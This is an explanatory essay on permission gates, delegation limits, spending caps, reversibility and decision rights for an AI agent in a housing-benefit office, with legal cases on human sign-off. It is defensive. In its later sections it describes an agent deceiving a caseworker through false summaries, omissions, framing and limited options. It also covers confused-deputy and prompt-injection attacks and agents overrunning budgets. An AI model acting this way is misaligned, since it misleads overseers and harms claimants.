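3. It looks for a permission that covers this call. If it finds none, it refuses. Nobody has to have thought of the call and forbidden it.
4. It compares the amount, the account and the date with the bounds in the permission.
5. If the permission requires an approval, it looks for one that covers this exact payment.
6. It makes the call with credentials that the agent never holds, and records the outcome.

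The agent must have no other route to the payment system. If it also has a caseworker's password, it can go around the gate.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a design for the software that runs agents, lets a task-specific permission limit how many times it can be used, as well as setting bounds and an expiry date. The permission for claim 2291 might allow one payment of at most €410 to the account on the claim form before 30 June. The design requires every check to succeed independently, so a human approval can't make up for a missing permission, and money left in the budget doesn't authorise anyone to spend it.

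The gate also needs an accurate record of what each tool does, and suppliers' descriptions are unreliable. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a language model sort tools by their descriptions into categories such as spending and deleting. In simulation, a ban on a category failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools that belonged to it. An office with a dozen tools can avoid this by having someone test each one and list its effects.

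A gate close to the agent can identify which claim the agent is working on, but it misses calls that take another route. A gate inside the payment system is much harder to bypass, but it may receive only an account number and a valid credential. Surapani and colleagues recommend several layers. For the housing office, a gate near the agent with access to the claim and a hard limit in the payment system would probably be enough.

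### Passing a permission on

Agents increasingly hand parts of a task to other agents. The housing agent might ask a second agent to write the award letter. The second agent needs the claim's outcome and a place to save a draft. It doesn't need the first agent's right to release payments, but it gets that right if it runs under the first agent's credentials.

The remedy comes from an older idea in operating systems. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a design for controlling agents at work, puts it as a rule that the holder of a permission can derive a weaker one to pass on, but never a stronger one. If *A*₁ is what the housing agent can execute and *A*₂ is what it passes to the letter-writer, then

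*A*₂ ⊆ *A*₁.

The housing agent can add conditions, such as "only claim 2291" or "only until five o'clock", but it cannot remove the ones it received. The gate has to enforce this, because an agent that can write its own permissions will eventually write one that is too broad.

Because of narrowing, no agent that joins later can do more to the office's existing records and accounts than the first permission allows. Whoever signs that permission therefore doesn't have to foresee how the agents will divide up the work.

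### The confused deputy

A program with broad rights can do harm when it acts for someone with narrower ones. Computer scientists call such a program a confused deputy. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a paper on how authority passes between programs, retells the classic case of a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. This compiler had the right to write usage statistics into a protected directory. A user asked it to save debugging output and gave the name of the billing file in the same directory. The user had no right to access that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the bills.

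Suppose a receptionist in the housing office may book appointments but not change bank details. A caller says that a landlord has a new account, and the receptionist passes this on to the agent, which has the right to edit payment records. The agent's credentials are valid, so the payment system makes the change. Nobody has broken in, and the receptionist may have meant well. Prompt injection is a variant in which the request comes from a document instead of a colleague.

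One fix is to let the agent do only what both it and the person asking may do. The *Five-Plane* design extends this to a whole chain of requests by taking the intersection of everyone's rights. For a requester with rights *R* and an agent with executable actions *A*, the gate accepts a call *x* only if

*x* ∈ *A* ∩ *R*.

This would stop both the receptionist's request and the salary query in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), which defines the problem for AI agents. In the salary query, an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent that has access to show everyone's pay.

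However, the office could not process claims if the rule applied to tenants. A tenant has no right to query the city's income records, but the agent has to query them to process the tenant's claim. It is more sensible to treat the tenant's form as starting the task and the office as authorising it, so *R* should be the rights the office attaches to processing that one claim. The gate therefore has to identify whose authority each call rests on, and a shared login hides this information.

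### Ten payments of €450

Suppose the office limits each payment to €500, and the agent sends ten payments of €450 to one landlord in an afternoon. It may have misread an error message as a failed payment and kept retrying. Each payment is below the limit, so the gate accepts all ten, and €4,500 leaves the account.

A limit on totals stops this. The gate keeps a running sum *s* of what the agent has paid that landlord this month and accepts a further payment *x* only if

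*s* + *x* ≤ *L*,

where *L* is the monthly limit. With *L* at €1,000, the first two payments bring the sum to €900, and the gate refuses the third because it would bring it to €1,350. Whether a call is in A now depends on earlier calls, so the gate needs a reliable memory of its own.

The check has to come before the payment. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 cases in which agents overran their spending limits, includes a test of a gateway that received the cost of each call only after the call. On average, the gateway exceeded its limit by the cost of the call that crossed the limit. In the housing office, such a gate would let the third payment through. Two simultaneous payments cause a similar problem if both are checked against the same outdated total, so the gate should reserve the money before it sends anything.

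Delegation can also break a limit on total spending. If the housing agent has €1,000 to spend and gives two helpers the same limit, the three of them can spend €3,000. *Concordat* (2026), a programming system for agents, prevents this by deducting each helper's allowance from the parent agent's. An early version let an agent increase its own allowance by giving a helper a negative one. The developers have fixed this, but the bug is a good reason to test a limit before relying on it.

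A limit on the total gives the office a known maximum loss, but the office still has to decide what to count. A housing association with 200 tenants on benefit should receive 200 payments a month, so a limit per landlord would either block legitimate rent payments or be too high to catch ten duplicates. A limit per claim works better because a household normally gets one payment a month. But it won't catch ten payments on ten invented claims, and no monthly limit catches a small error that recurs every month for years.

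Tiffany and colleagues offer a stricter kind of rule, in which earlier results determine what the agent may do next. In their example, a user asks an agent to refund whoever sent money last week. The agent must first read the list of transactions, and can then pay only a sender on that list, and only an amount that appears there. The housing office could require each payment to match an approved award that has not yet been paid. The second €450 payment would then fail because no unpaid award would match it. The ten invented claims would still be paid if someone had approved them.

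### Drafts, held payments and sent payments

An agent may have permission to make a tool call that the office could not undo if it were a mistake. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) treats reversibility as a separate property of an action and sorts tool calls into five levels. For an action to count as fully reversible, someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever acted must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it.

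A draft letter usually meets all three, unless the office's website shows drafts to tenants. A payment queued until six o'clock meets them as long as the agent can cancel it. A sent payment does not meet them, because the office needs the landlord or the bank to return the money. The landlord may already have spent it, and even if the office gets the full amount back, Waghmare and Sufi would call that compensation rather than restoration.

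| Action | How the office can undo it | Suitable permission for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a letter | Delete the draft | Create, change and delete drafts for its own claims |
| Hold a payment | Cancel it before release | Create one per approved award, and cancel only those it created |
| Send a payment | Ask someone else to return the money | Only with an approval of that payment on file |

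The office has to prepare a way to undo an action before the agent takes it. Before each change, *CoAgent* (2026), a system for agents that work on the same data, saves whatever is needed to reverse it later. It treats external emails and executed payments as irreversible and delays them until the agents ahead in the queue have finished their work.

Holding a payment helps only if the payment can still be stopped. Shajari describes a trading order that the system approves and queues. Before the order is sent, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit. A program that treats the queued order as settled will send it anyway, so Shajari has the system check the agent's authority again at the moment of sending. Similarly, if a tenant tells the housing office at three o'clock that she has moved out, the six o'clock run should check for that change before sending the payment.

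Restoring an old state can also do damage. In file tests by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring a saved copy erased changes that someone else had made in the meantime. An agent that restores the morning version of a case file could delete a note the caseworker added at noon. If it cancels a rent payment, the tenant may get a warning from her landlord. The right to undo therefore belongs in A, with its own limits.

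The levels are rough. Sufi reviewed 148 of the pair's draft ratings with AI suggestions. He agreed with only 75 and rated most of the others as harder to undo. The pair's rule of treating unfamiliar tools as irreversible until someone shows otherwise therefore seems wise. Reversibility also differs from seriousness, since a misspelt name in a sent letter is irreversible but trivial.

### Tasks completed behind a gate

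One objection to limits this tight is that they will make the agent useless. The people who write the rules have to guess what the work will require, and an agent whose requests are often refused may be slower than a caseworker using a spreadsheet.

Tiffany and colleagues measured how much limiting an agent's actions reduces the number of tasks it completes. In their system, a language model writes a set of rules for each task before the agent starts, and a gate enforces them. On AgentDojo's 97 short office tasks, agents behind the gate completed one to five fewer tasks than agents with no limits, depending on the model. On 20 longer tasks, each run with four models, agents succeeded in 43 of 80 runs behind the gate and 45 of 80 without it. This loss is far smaller than the 21.6-percentage-point drop with the CaMeL separation on professional tasks, although the two studies used different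 tests.

Most of the failures came from rules based on wrong guesses about the data. One rule used "London Luxury Hotel" where the database had "London Luxury". A benefit office should have fewer such failures because it handles the same sort of claim every day and can correct a bad rule once. It could also write its rules by hand. If a model writes them, the model should only be able to narrow what a named person has already signed.

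On the longer tasks, the agent did better under detailed rules than under a plain list of permitted tools. A list can only allow a tool for every purpose or block it entirely, and the model that wrote the lists often left out risky tools that the agent needed. A cautious office may therefore get more done by letting the agent make payments up to €500 on approved awards than by withholding the payment tool.

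Zhang reports a still better result, with 33 of 33 tasks completed and no wrongful refusal in 119 checks, but presents it as describing one configuration, not a general rate. In Yan's study, 113 people supervised a simulated agent through a day of errands. They let through over 90 per cent of the necessary actions, both when they approved every action and when a model cleared the routine ones. But people who could set standing rules chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the unnecessary actions that came back to them. Asking a person for approval prevents unnecessary actions only when that person refuses them, and frequent questions are tiring.

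The objection holds when limits are badly written or when the work is too varied for anyone to predict what it will need, but it is weak for housing benefit.

### A permitted payment that is wrong

Tiffany and colleagues also assumed the worst case, in which an attacker fully controls the agent, and asked which attacks the rules would still prevent. The rules ruled out 93 to 95 per cent of attacks on the short tasks and 65 per cent on the full set of longer tasks, which only one model was tested on. The attacks on the longer tasks relied on tools that the task itself required. One such attack was to change a rejection to a strong recommendation in a summary of job interviews that the agent had to write anyway.

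Honest mistakes can pass the gate in the same way. Suppose the agent proposes €410 for claim 2291. The amount matches the award, the account is the one on the form, the month's total is fine and the approval is on file. But the tenant's daughter moved out in April, and the award still counts her as a member of the household. The gate has no rule that checks who belongs to the household. The office could add one that compares each claim with the population register. That would catch this case, but it wouldn't settle whether a daughter who studies in another city and comes home every weekend still belongs to the household.

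## What the agent may decide

Decision authority, D, is the right to settle a question in a way that binds the institution. Suppose an office has to determine whether a daughter who studies in another city and comes home every weekend still belongs to the household. Caseworkers can't settle this from the population register, and two experienced ones might disagree. But once the person with the right to decide has decided, the office has to pay on that basis until someone formally changes the decision.

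The caseworker can ignore an agent's note that says "the daughter counts" without having to explain why. Once she records the same words as her finding, the payment program acts on them, the tenant can rely on them, and a colleague who disagrees has to reopen the case.

An agent may be able to bind the office without having the right to do so. Suppose the agent mistakenly sends a tenant a letter awarding €410 that nobody approved. The office may well have to honour the letter, or at least go through a formal procedure to withdraw it, because the tenant could not have known that the award was unapproved. The agent had no authority over that award, but its A included a call that announces awards. The office therefore has to block that call until a decision is on file.

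### Four stages of one claim

Darapaneni and colleagues separate prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and want controls to tighten at each stage. For example, a waiter whose wages vary with the season qualifies for a benefit if his income over the coming year stays below a limit. The agent predicts a 60 per cent chance that it will, and recommends an award of €410 a month. The caseworker decides that he is entitled to it from June. The payment system executes the decision by sending the money.

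The recommendation contains a judgment that the prediction does not. Let *p* be the probability that the waiter qualifies, *R* the harm of wrongly refusing him and *W* the harm of wrongly paying him. Refusing has an expected harm of *pR* and paying one of (1 − *p*)*W*, so the agent should recommend an award if

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *R*).

If the office thinks a wrongful refusal is twice as bad as a wrongful payment, the threshold is one third, and the agent recommends paying the waiter. If it thinks a wrongful payment is twice as bad, perhaps because he would end up in debt to the city, the threshold is two thirds, and the agent recommends refusal on the same prediction. Whoever sets the ratio influences every uncertain claim. The head of benefits should set it, but a developer could easily end up doing so by leaving a default unchanged.

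Tighter controls at each stage make sense for execution because money is hard to recover once it is paid. They are less useful if the caseworker accepts every recommendation, because the agent has then in effect decided the case before it reaches her.

### Who has the right and who has the information

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. In their account, a superior can always overrule her subordinate. But if he knows far more about the matter and wants roughly what she wants, overruling him would probably make things worse, so she sensibly accepts his proposal.

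Their model has a superior and a subordinate choosing among projects that look alike until someone investigates. The superior finds out what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. Raising either probability takes effort. If the superior is informed, she picks her favourite, which is worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it. On average it is worth *αB* to her, where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests coincide. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Before the cost of her effort, she can expect

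*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

The subordinate has real authority whenever he is informed and his superior isn't. This happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, where *E* is the probability that the superior is informed and *e* is the probability that the subordinate is. Suppose a caseworker is informed about 20 per cent of claims and the agent is informed about 90 per cent. The agent's proposal then prevails in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent of claims, although the caseworker has all the formal authority.

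In the model, she might also check less as the agent improves, because she gains less from doing so. Finding out for herself gets her *B* instead of the *eαB* she could expect by relying on the agent, a gain of (1 − *αe*)*B*. With *α* at 0.95, that gain falls from 52.5 per cent of *B* when the agent is informed half the time to 14.5 per cent when it is informed 90 per cent of the time. If checking a file takes as long as before, she has much less reason to do it. Real authority can therefore move to the agent without a new formal grant of authority.

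A superior is more likely to accept a proposal after a cursory look when she has many subordinates, and so less time for each, or when a decision is urgent. A housing office with a backlog has both problems.

Some of the theory doesn't carry over to software. Aghion and Tirole's subordinate has interests of his own, such as perks and a career. An AI agent's proposals may diverge from the office's wishes for other reasons, for instance because the supplier tuned it to close cases quickly. More importantly, Aghion and Tirole's main reasons for delegating formal authority are that employees investigate harder when the boss can't overrule them, and may accept lower pay in return for the right to decide. Neither is a reason to enlarge an AI agent's D. Saving the caseworker's time on minor questions is still a reason to delegate, but a much narrower one.

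Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by counting how often superiors overrule subordinates. They add that the count needs correcting because subordinates hold back proposals they expect to be rejected. An agent trained on the office's past decisions would affect the count in a similar way, since it would propose whatever caseworkers usually accept. Caseworkers might reject only 1 per cent of its proposals because the agent is nearly always right or because nobody is reading them.

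### Decisions that do not look like decisions

If the agent's output would change the tenant's position without anyone else acting, the agent has made a decision, whatever the office calls it. A recommendation would sit in the file until someone acted on it.

Suppose 600 benefit claims are waiting and the office handles 30 a day, so the last one waits 20 working days. An agent told to finish as many claims as possible puts the simple ones first. Self-employed tenants and families with complicated circumstances go to the back, including a woman with an eviction hearing in ten days. A caseworker approves her claim after she has lost the flat. The agent decided who would get help in time by choosing the order, even though it refused no one. The head of benefits could prevent this by signing an ordering rule, such as eviction dates first and then date of receipt, and having the agent only apply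 it.

Recruitment has the same difficulty, since recruiters may never read the application of a candidate near the bottom of a ranked list. The recruitment software company X0PA keeps human checkpoints at shortlisting as well as final selection, according to a case study in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

Closing a claim as incomplete can have the same effect as refusing it. If an agent asks a tenant for a missing payslip, waits 14 days and closes the file, the statistics show no refusal, but the tenant gets no money and may have to apply again from a later date. Her employer may not issue payslips. The agent can reasonably decide whether a document is missing, but a caseworker should decide whether the claim should end because of it.

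An agent's choice of rule can be easy to miss. For example, when two sisters share a flat, the office has to treat them as one household or two. If they are one household, their combined income is over the limit. Once the agent has chosen, the rest is arithmetic, and a caseworker who checks only the arithmetic will find it correct even if the agent chose the wrong rule. Paying one sister therefore decides who belongs to the household and how much it should get, so the approval has to cover both decisions.

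Suppose a proposed award takes effect on Friday unless the caseworker objects. If she read the proposal and was content with it, she arguably approved it. If she was home with flu and never read it, nobody with authority approved it, yet the file looks the same in both cases.

Aghion and Tirole analyse a similar arrangement, in which the subordinate acts first and the superior can reverse his decision at a cost. She does so only when the mistake would cost her more than the reversal. If reopening an award takes €100 of staff time, a caseworker who weighs only the office's costs will leave errors that cost the office less than that, and the agent in effect decides those cases. An office might accept this, but it should then sign a grant giving the agent that authority instead of recording approvals that nobody gave.

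IMDA recommends the opposite default, that an action does not go ahead if the human supervisor is unreachable. That is safer for the office's money, but a tenant who needed the award by Friday does not get it in time. Whichever default it chooses, the office needs a deputy who can approve claims.

Asking what happens if everyone does nothing also misses some cases. Some recommendations have no effect until a person acts on them, but people almost always do. Courts and legislators have had to decide whether the person's signature matters in such cases.

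### When a human sign-off counts in law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. An institution might try to avoid the article by having a person sign the decision.

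The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a version of this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had turned down a woman after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked what data the company held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

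The German court that referred the case saw that this would leave her unable to get an explanation from either company. SCHUFA would not have to explain the decision because it had not made one, and the lender couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had produced it. The CJEU ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that the judges saw a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22 if a score counted only as preparation for a decision. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* highlights the judges' observation that a low score leads to refusal in almost all cases.

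In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the lender had formal authority, but the court looked at who had real authority. The court did not specify what counts as "strongly", and a commentary on the legal site Mondaq treats the practical meaning as an open question.

The ruling doesn't apply directly to a housing office, where one institution runs the agent and employs the caseworker, so the tenant at least knows whom to ask. The reasoning about circumvention still seems to apply. The finding about low scores also suggests that an office should examine refusals separately. Suppose the agent proposes 800 awards and 200 refusals, and caseworkers change 160 of the awards but only one of the refusals. They have changed about 16 per cent of all proposals, which looks like serious review, but only 0.5 per cent of the refusals.

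Article 22 remains in force unchanged. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the European Commission's proposal would weaken the article, which is currently a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft by the member states dropped the proposed change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states have since agreed a negotiating position on the wider package, but The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks can begin only once the European Parliament has agreed its own.

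Britain rewrote its version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it, and anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the result. The provisions, which took effect in February 2026, allow more automated decisions than before, provided people can learn about them, make their case, get a human to intervene and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, which many benefit files contain.

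California's privacy regulator is more specific about what the human has to do. Its rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, employment and health care. A reviewer counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The regulations took effect in January 2026, but businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part. The rules bind businesses, so they would not cover a Californian city's benefit office. The three conditions are still the most useful of these tests for an office, because someone can check each of them.

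### Cigna's bulk denials

In March 2023 ProPublica reported how the American health insurer Cigna rejected certain claims. A program compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it. If they didn't match, the claim went to a company doctor, who could sign off denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna replied that the system speeds up payment for routine procedures and that the patients had already received their care.

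None of the three legal tests governed those denials, but they are useful for judging them. The doctors drew on the program's result about as strongly as anyone could, so the reasoning in SCHUFA would treat that result as the decision. Under the British test, 1.2 seconds seems too short for meaningful involvement. The doctors presumably knew what a mismatch meant and had the authority to pay the claim, as California requires, but they fail its test because they did not analyse anything else. Competence and full formal authority therefore do not ensure that the person who signs a decision is the one who made it.

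Cigna's best defence is probably that people made the decision earlier, when they drew up the list. An institution can settle a whole class of cases by rule, as a housing office does when it sets an income limit. But ProPublica also reported that many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. A general rule doesn't meet that duty to consider the individual case, and a doctor's signature on each denial suggests a review that did not take place.

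The program was a simple matching tool, far less capable than a current AI agent. California now has a stricter rule for insurers. Since January 2025, only a licensed physician or other qualified professional may deny care on grounds of medical necessity, though a program may still approve it.

### Why keep some decisions for people

The case for reserving decisions such as refusals of housing benefit can be set out as follows:

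1. A refusal puts a serious burden on someone who cannot take her claim to a competing office.
2. An institution may impose such a burden only if it gives its actual reasons, if somebody can depart from the rule where the rule misfires, and if somebody answers for the result.
3. An agent that decides alone cannot meet all of these requirements.
4. A person should therefore make the decision.

The requirement to give reasons is the easiest for an agent to meet. IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not be a faithful explanation of what it did, but people also invent reasons after they decide. If the letter says that the income is €2,100 and the limit is €2,000, the tenant can check both figures without knowing what happened inside the model. Reasons are harder to check when the decision depends on judgment, as with the daughter who comes home at weekends.

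Noticing that a rule fits a case badly does not give an agent the authority to depart from it. Suppose a city office requires every landlord to confirm the tenant's address, and a woman in a refuge cannot ask for that without revealing where she is. An agent might spot the problem as quickly as a caseworker, but if it had general permission to waive rules, it would be making policy for the city. The agent could instead propose an exception and leave the decision to someone who has the right to grant it.

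Someone also has to answer for the refusal. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for organisations that use agents, notes that agents lack clear legal status, moral responsibility and any incentive to protect a reputation. A tenant can't usefully complain to an agent, and the office can't discipline one.

Even so, the conclusion is stronger than the premises support. The head of benefits could answer for an agent's refusals as she does for a trainee's, and a caseworker could grant exceptions on appeal. The argument establishes that a tenant must be able to reach a person with the power to change the result, but that person need not always make the first decision.

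Whether she should depends on what the tenant loses in the meantime and on how many tenants would appeal. A tenant whose award is €5 too low can wait for an appeal, but one who is refused just before an eviction could lose their home before the appeal is heard. Appeals may also be rare. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only about 5 per cent of patients to appeal one group of these denials. So the office should have a person decide on refusals before the letter goes out.

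### If the agent decides better

One objection to requiring a human decision is that tenants want the right answer, and the agent may get it right more often. Suppose the agent makes 20 errors in 1,000 claims and caseworkers make 50. The requirement would then harm 30 more households, and knowing that a person made the mistake would be little comfort to them.

The office also cannot assume that a caseworker and an agent together will do better than either alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. Where the AI was better than the person, adding the person tended to reduce performance. The experiments were published between 2020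 and mid-2023, so the models they tested are outdated, though the finding about people may be less so.

More recent trials have had mixed results. Bean and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 1,300 members of the public to work through medical scenarios, with some participants using a language model. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than those without them. The participants were not trained reviewers and the models dated from 2024, but the result shows that people using a model can perform much worse than the model does alone.

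A Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening had a much better result. It randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each scan and sent most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. Radiologists still decided whom to call back. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that screening with AI detected 29 per cent more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading by 44 per cent. Final results in 2026 showed no increase in cancers that appear between screenings.

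Jabarian and Henkel (2025) found something similar in hiring. From a pool of 70,000, they randomly assigned applicants for customer-service jobs to an interview with either a human recruiter or an AI. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in both groups. Applicants the AI interviewed received 12 per cent more offers, and more of them were still in the job a month later.

In both trials the AI took over part of the work and people kept the final decision. That is encouraging for an office that wants to use an agent without expanding what the agent may decide. But neither trial let the AI make the final decision alone, so we can't conclude from them that keeping people in charge of it improved the results. The AI in the Swedish trial also determined how much human attention each scan received, which is the same kind of decision as ordering a queue.

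The best reply to the objection is that accuracy can only be measured against a correct answer. The office can check whether the agent added up three payslips correctly, but it has no correct answer on record for whether two sisters form one household. If it scores the agent against past caseworkers' answers, it measures agreement with them. Errors can also fall unevenly. The agent's 20 errors might all concern self-employed tenants while the caseworkers' 50 are spread across all groups, in which case the lower total would hide a serious injustice to one group.

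This reply is much weaker when the facts can be checked and the agent's errors are few and well spread. An office that still insists on a human decision in such cases should admit that it is accepting more wrong results and say what the tenants get in return. It would often do better to let the agent grant straightforward claims and require a person to decide refusals. Wrong awards would still be a problem because the city may later demand the money back, so the office should cap the amount the agent can award.

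### How two frameworks assign decision rights

The World Economic Forum defines an agent's authority as its permissions to read, write, communicate or transact, plus the authority to make binding commitments where the organisation explicitly grants it. Under this definition, an agent does not gain decision authority (D) by accumulating permissions, which is consistent with granting that authority separately.

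In the playbook, "decision rights" belong to people. Each deployment needs named owners for the agent's role and scope, for granting and expanding its authority, for accepting the risk, for supervising actions with serious consequences and for approving changes. The organisation then sorts the agent's actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. It also assigns a checkpoint and an approver to every output with a significant legal, financial or similar impact, and the checkpoint can be a program that applies a fixed rule.

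In the housing office, refusing a claim would clearly need a checkpoint, but sorting the queue might not get one because somebody first has to recognise that sorting has serious consequences. The playbook works best for an office that has already looked for decisions that are easy to overlook.

Singapore's framework, which the government launched in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*). IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space (or "authority"), meaning what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy (or "decision-making"), meaning how freely it can choose its steps. This leaves no separate place for D, which differs from autonomy because an agent may refuse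 many claims while following a fixed procedure, or plan its own research without deciding anything for the institution.

The framework's case studies are clearer than its definitions. At Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC, agents read tax and company documents and draft a memo on where a client's wealth came from. The bank lists "no decision authority" as a separate limit, and designated people validate and approve the memo.

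Dayos, a software company, scores each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review is realistic. Its agent handles 60 per cent of requests without an engineer, subject to an audit every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, it diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent does not work on the remaining 10 per cent, which includes security changes.

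The scheme is sensible, but the fully automated group includes requests for access, which Dayos classes as reversible. The company can withdraw access later, but it can't make someone forget what he has read. The person who requests access also confirms the agent's proposal, so his confirmation shows that he is satisfied, not that he was entitled to the access.

### Five steps in the housing office

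An office can apply all this by going through its workflow step by step. In the version below, the agent decides two narrow questions, using rules that people set in advance. The caseworker decides who belongs to the household, whether the tenant is entitled, how much the tenant gets, and whether to close an incomplete claim.

| Step | K: what the agent can know | A: what it can execute | D: what it may settle |
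|---|---|---|---|
| Order the queue | Date of receipt and any eviction date | Set each claim's place in the queue | Each claim's place, under the ordering rule signed by the head of benefits |
| Check completeness | Claim form, attachments and the list of required documents | Send a standard request for a missing document | Whether a document is missing, but not whether to close the claim |
| Assess the claim | Claim form, attachments and this household's income records | Save a proposal that lists every open question about the household | Nothing |
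| Award or refuse | The proposal and the caseworker's recorded decision | Draft the letter, and send it only once the decision is on file | Nothing |
| Pay | The approved award, the account on the form and this month's payments | Release one payment a month for each approved award | Nothing |

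## When the agent prepares what the reviewer sees

The caseworker in the housing office decides every award, but she works from a proposal that the agent wrote. The approval request is everything she has in front of her when she decides: the proposed action, the summary and the evidence. An agent that writes the request can steer her decision without any authority to decide. It can affect which claims she sees first, which options she can choose from, and which facts she reads, as well as their order and wording. This still satisfies the rule about approvals, because someone with the right authority did approve.

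Suppose Mr Aydin applies for a benefit. His daughter Elif studies in another city and comes home every weekend. The agent's request could mislead the caseworker in four ways.

It could contain a false statement. According to the summary, the income register confirms Mr Aydin's wages, but the agent never queried the register.

The summary could list his three payslips correctly but leave out a letter from his employer, who is cutting his hours from June.

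The agent could frame a fact in a way that favours one answer. "The daughter has moved out and visits at weekends" and "the daughter lives at home and studies away during the week" describe the same arrangement. A caseworker is more likely to count the daughter, Elif, as a member of the household after reading the second.

The agent could also limit the reviewer's options. The request offers only two buttons, one to approve €290 for a single person and one to refuse, although the office's rules also allow a provisional award while the caseworker finds out more.

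Each of the four faults needs a different check, so an office that tests its agent only for false statements will miss the other three. Comparing the summary with a log of the agent's tool calls exposes the false statement about the register. Somebody has to look in the file to find the missing letter, because a summary can leave out the letter and still be true. The caseworker needs Mr Aydin's own description of where Elif lives to correct the framing, and she needs the rules to notice the missing option.

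A misleading arrangement of true statements can deceive AI models too. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) selected and ordered accurate posts about news events to suggest a rumour that none of the posts established. Most of the models they tested usually accepted the rumour.

### Conclusions move up and the evidence stays behind

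Summaries create a similar problem even when nobody intends to mislead. *Organizations* (March and Simon, 1958) uses the term "uncertainty absorption" for drawing conclusions from a body of evidence and passing on the conclusions instead of the evidence. The recipient can't easily judge whether the conclusions are right, so she has to judge whether to trust their source.

Mr Aydin's payslips show €1,450, €2,210 and €1,720, and the income limit is €2,000 a month. The agent averages them and writes "monthly income €1,793". In the proposal, this becomes "income below the limit". The monthly statistics for the head of benefits then count the claim as eligible. The average hides the variation between months, including one month above the limit, and the proposal leaves out how close the average is to the limit. The statistics show no sign of the doubt about his income, although nobody resolved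 it.

An institution can't avoid this altogether. The head of benefits cannot read 600 files, and a caseworker who checked every figure from scratch would have no use for an agent. But whoever turns evidence into conclusions gains influence over the people who rely on those conclusions. This is one way an agent can acquire real authority while the caseworker keeps the formal authority. The office should therefore decide which doubts can be left out at each step. For Mr Aydin, the agent could write "€1,450 to €2,210, average €1,793, above the limit in one month of three", which takes one more line and leaves the judgment to the caseworker.

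Uncertainty can also disappear before there is a claim to decide. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes how AI systems in welfare agencies and other institutions help define what a decision is about, for example by turning need into a predicted cost or risk into a probability. If the housing office sorts tenants by a need score, a caseworker who sees a 4 doesn't know whether it reflects the rent, the children or a missing entry. She may also forget that somebody chose what counts as need.

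### Agenda control

In April 2026, RAND, an American research institute, published *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), which analyzes this kind of influence using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A coalition is decisive for a question if its members can settle that question by agreeing. A decisive coalition is minimal if the loss of any one member would make it no longer decisive.

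Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways in which AI can reduce people's control. Suppose a refusal in the housing office needs the agreement of a caseworker and a team leader, who together form a minimal coalition. In human disenfranchisement, the office drops the team leader's signature, so fewer people take part in the decision. In AI enfranchisement, the office replaces her signature with the agent's, so the agent joins the coalition and can block a refusal. In agenda control, both signatures stay, but the agent determines which alternatives the two women see.

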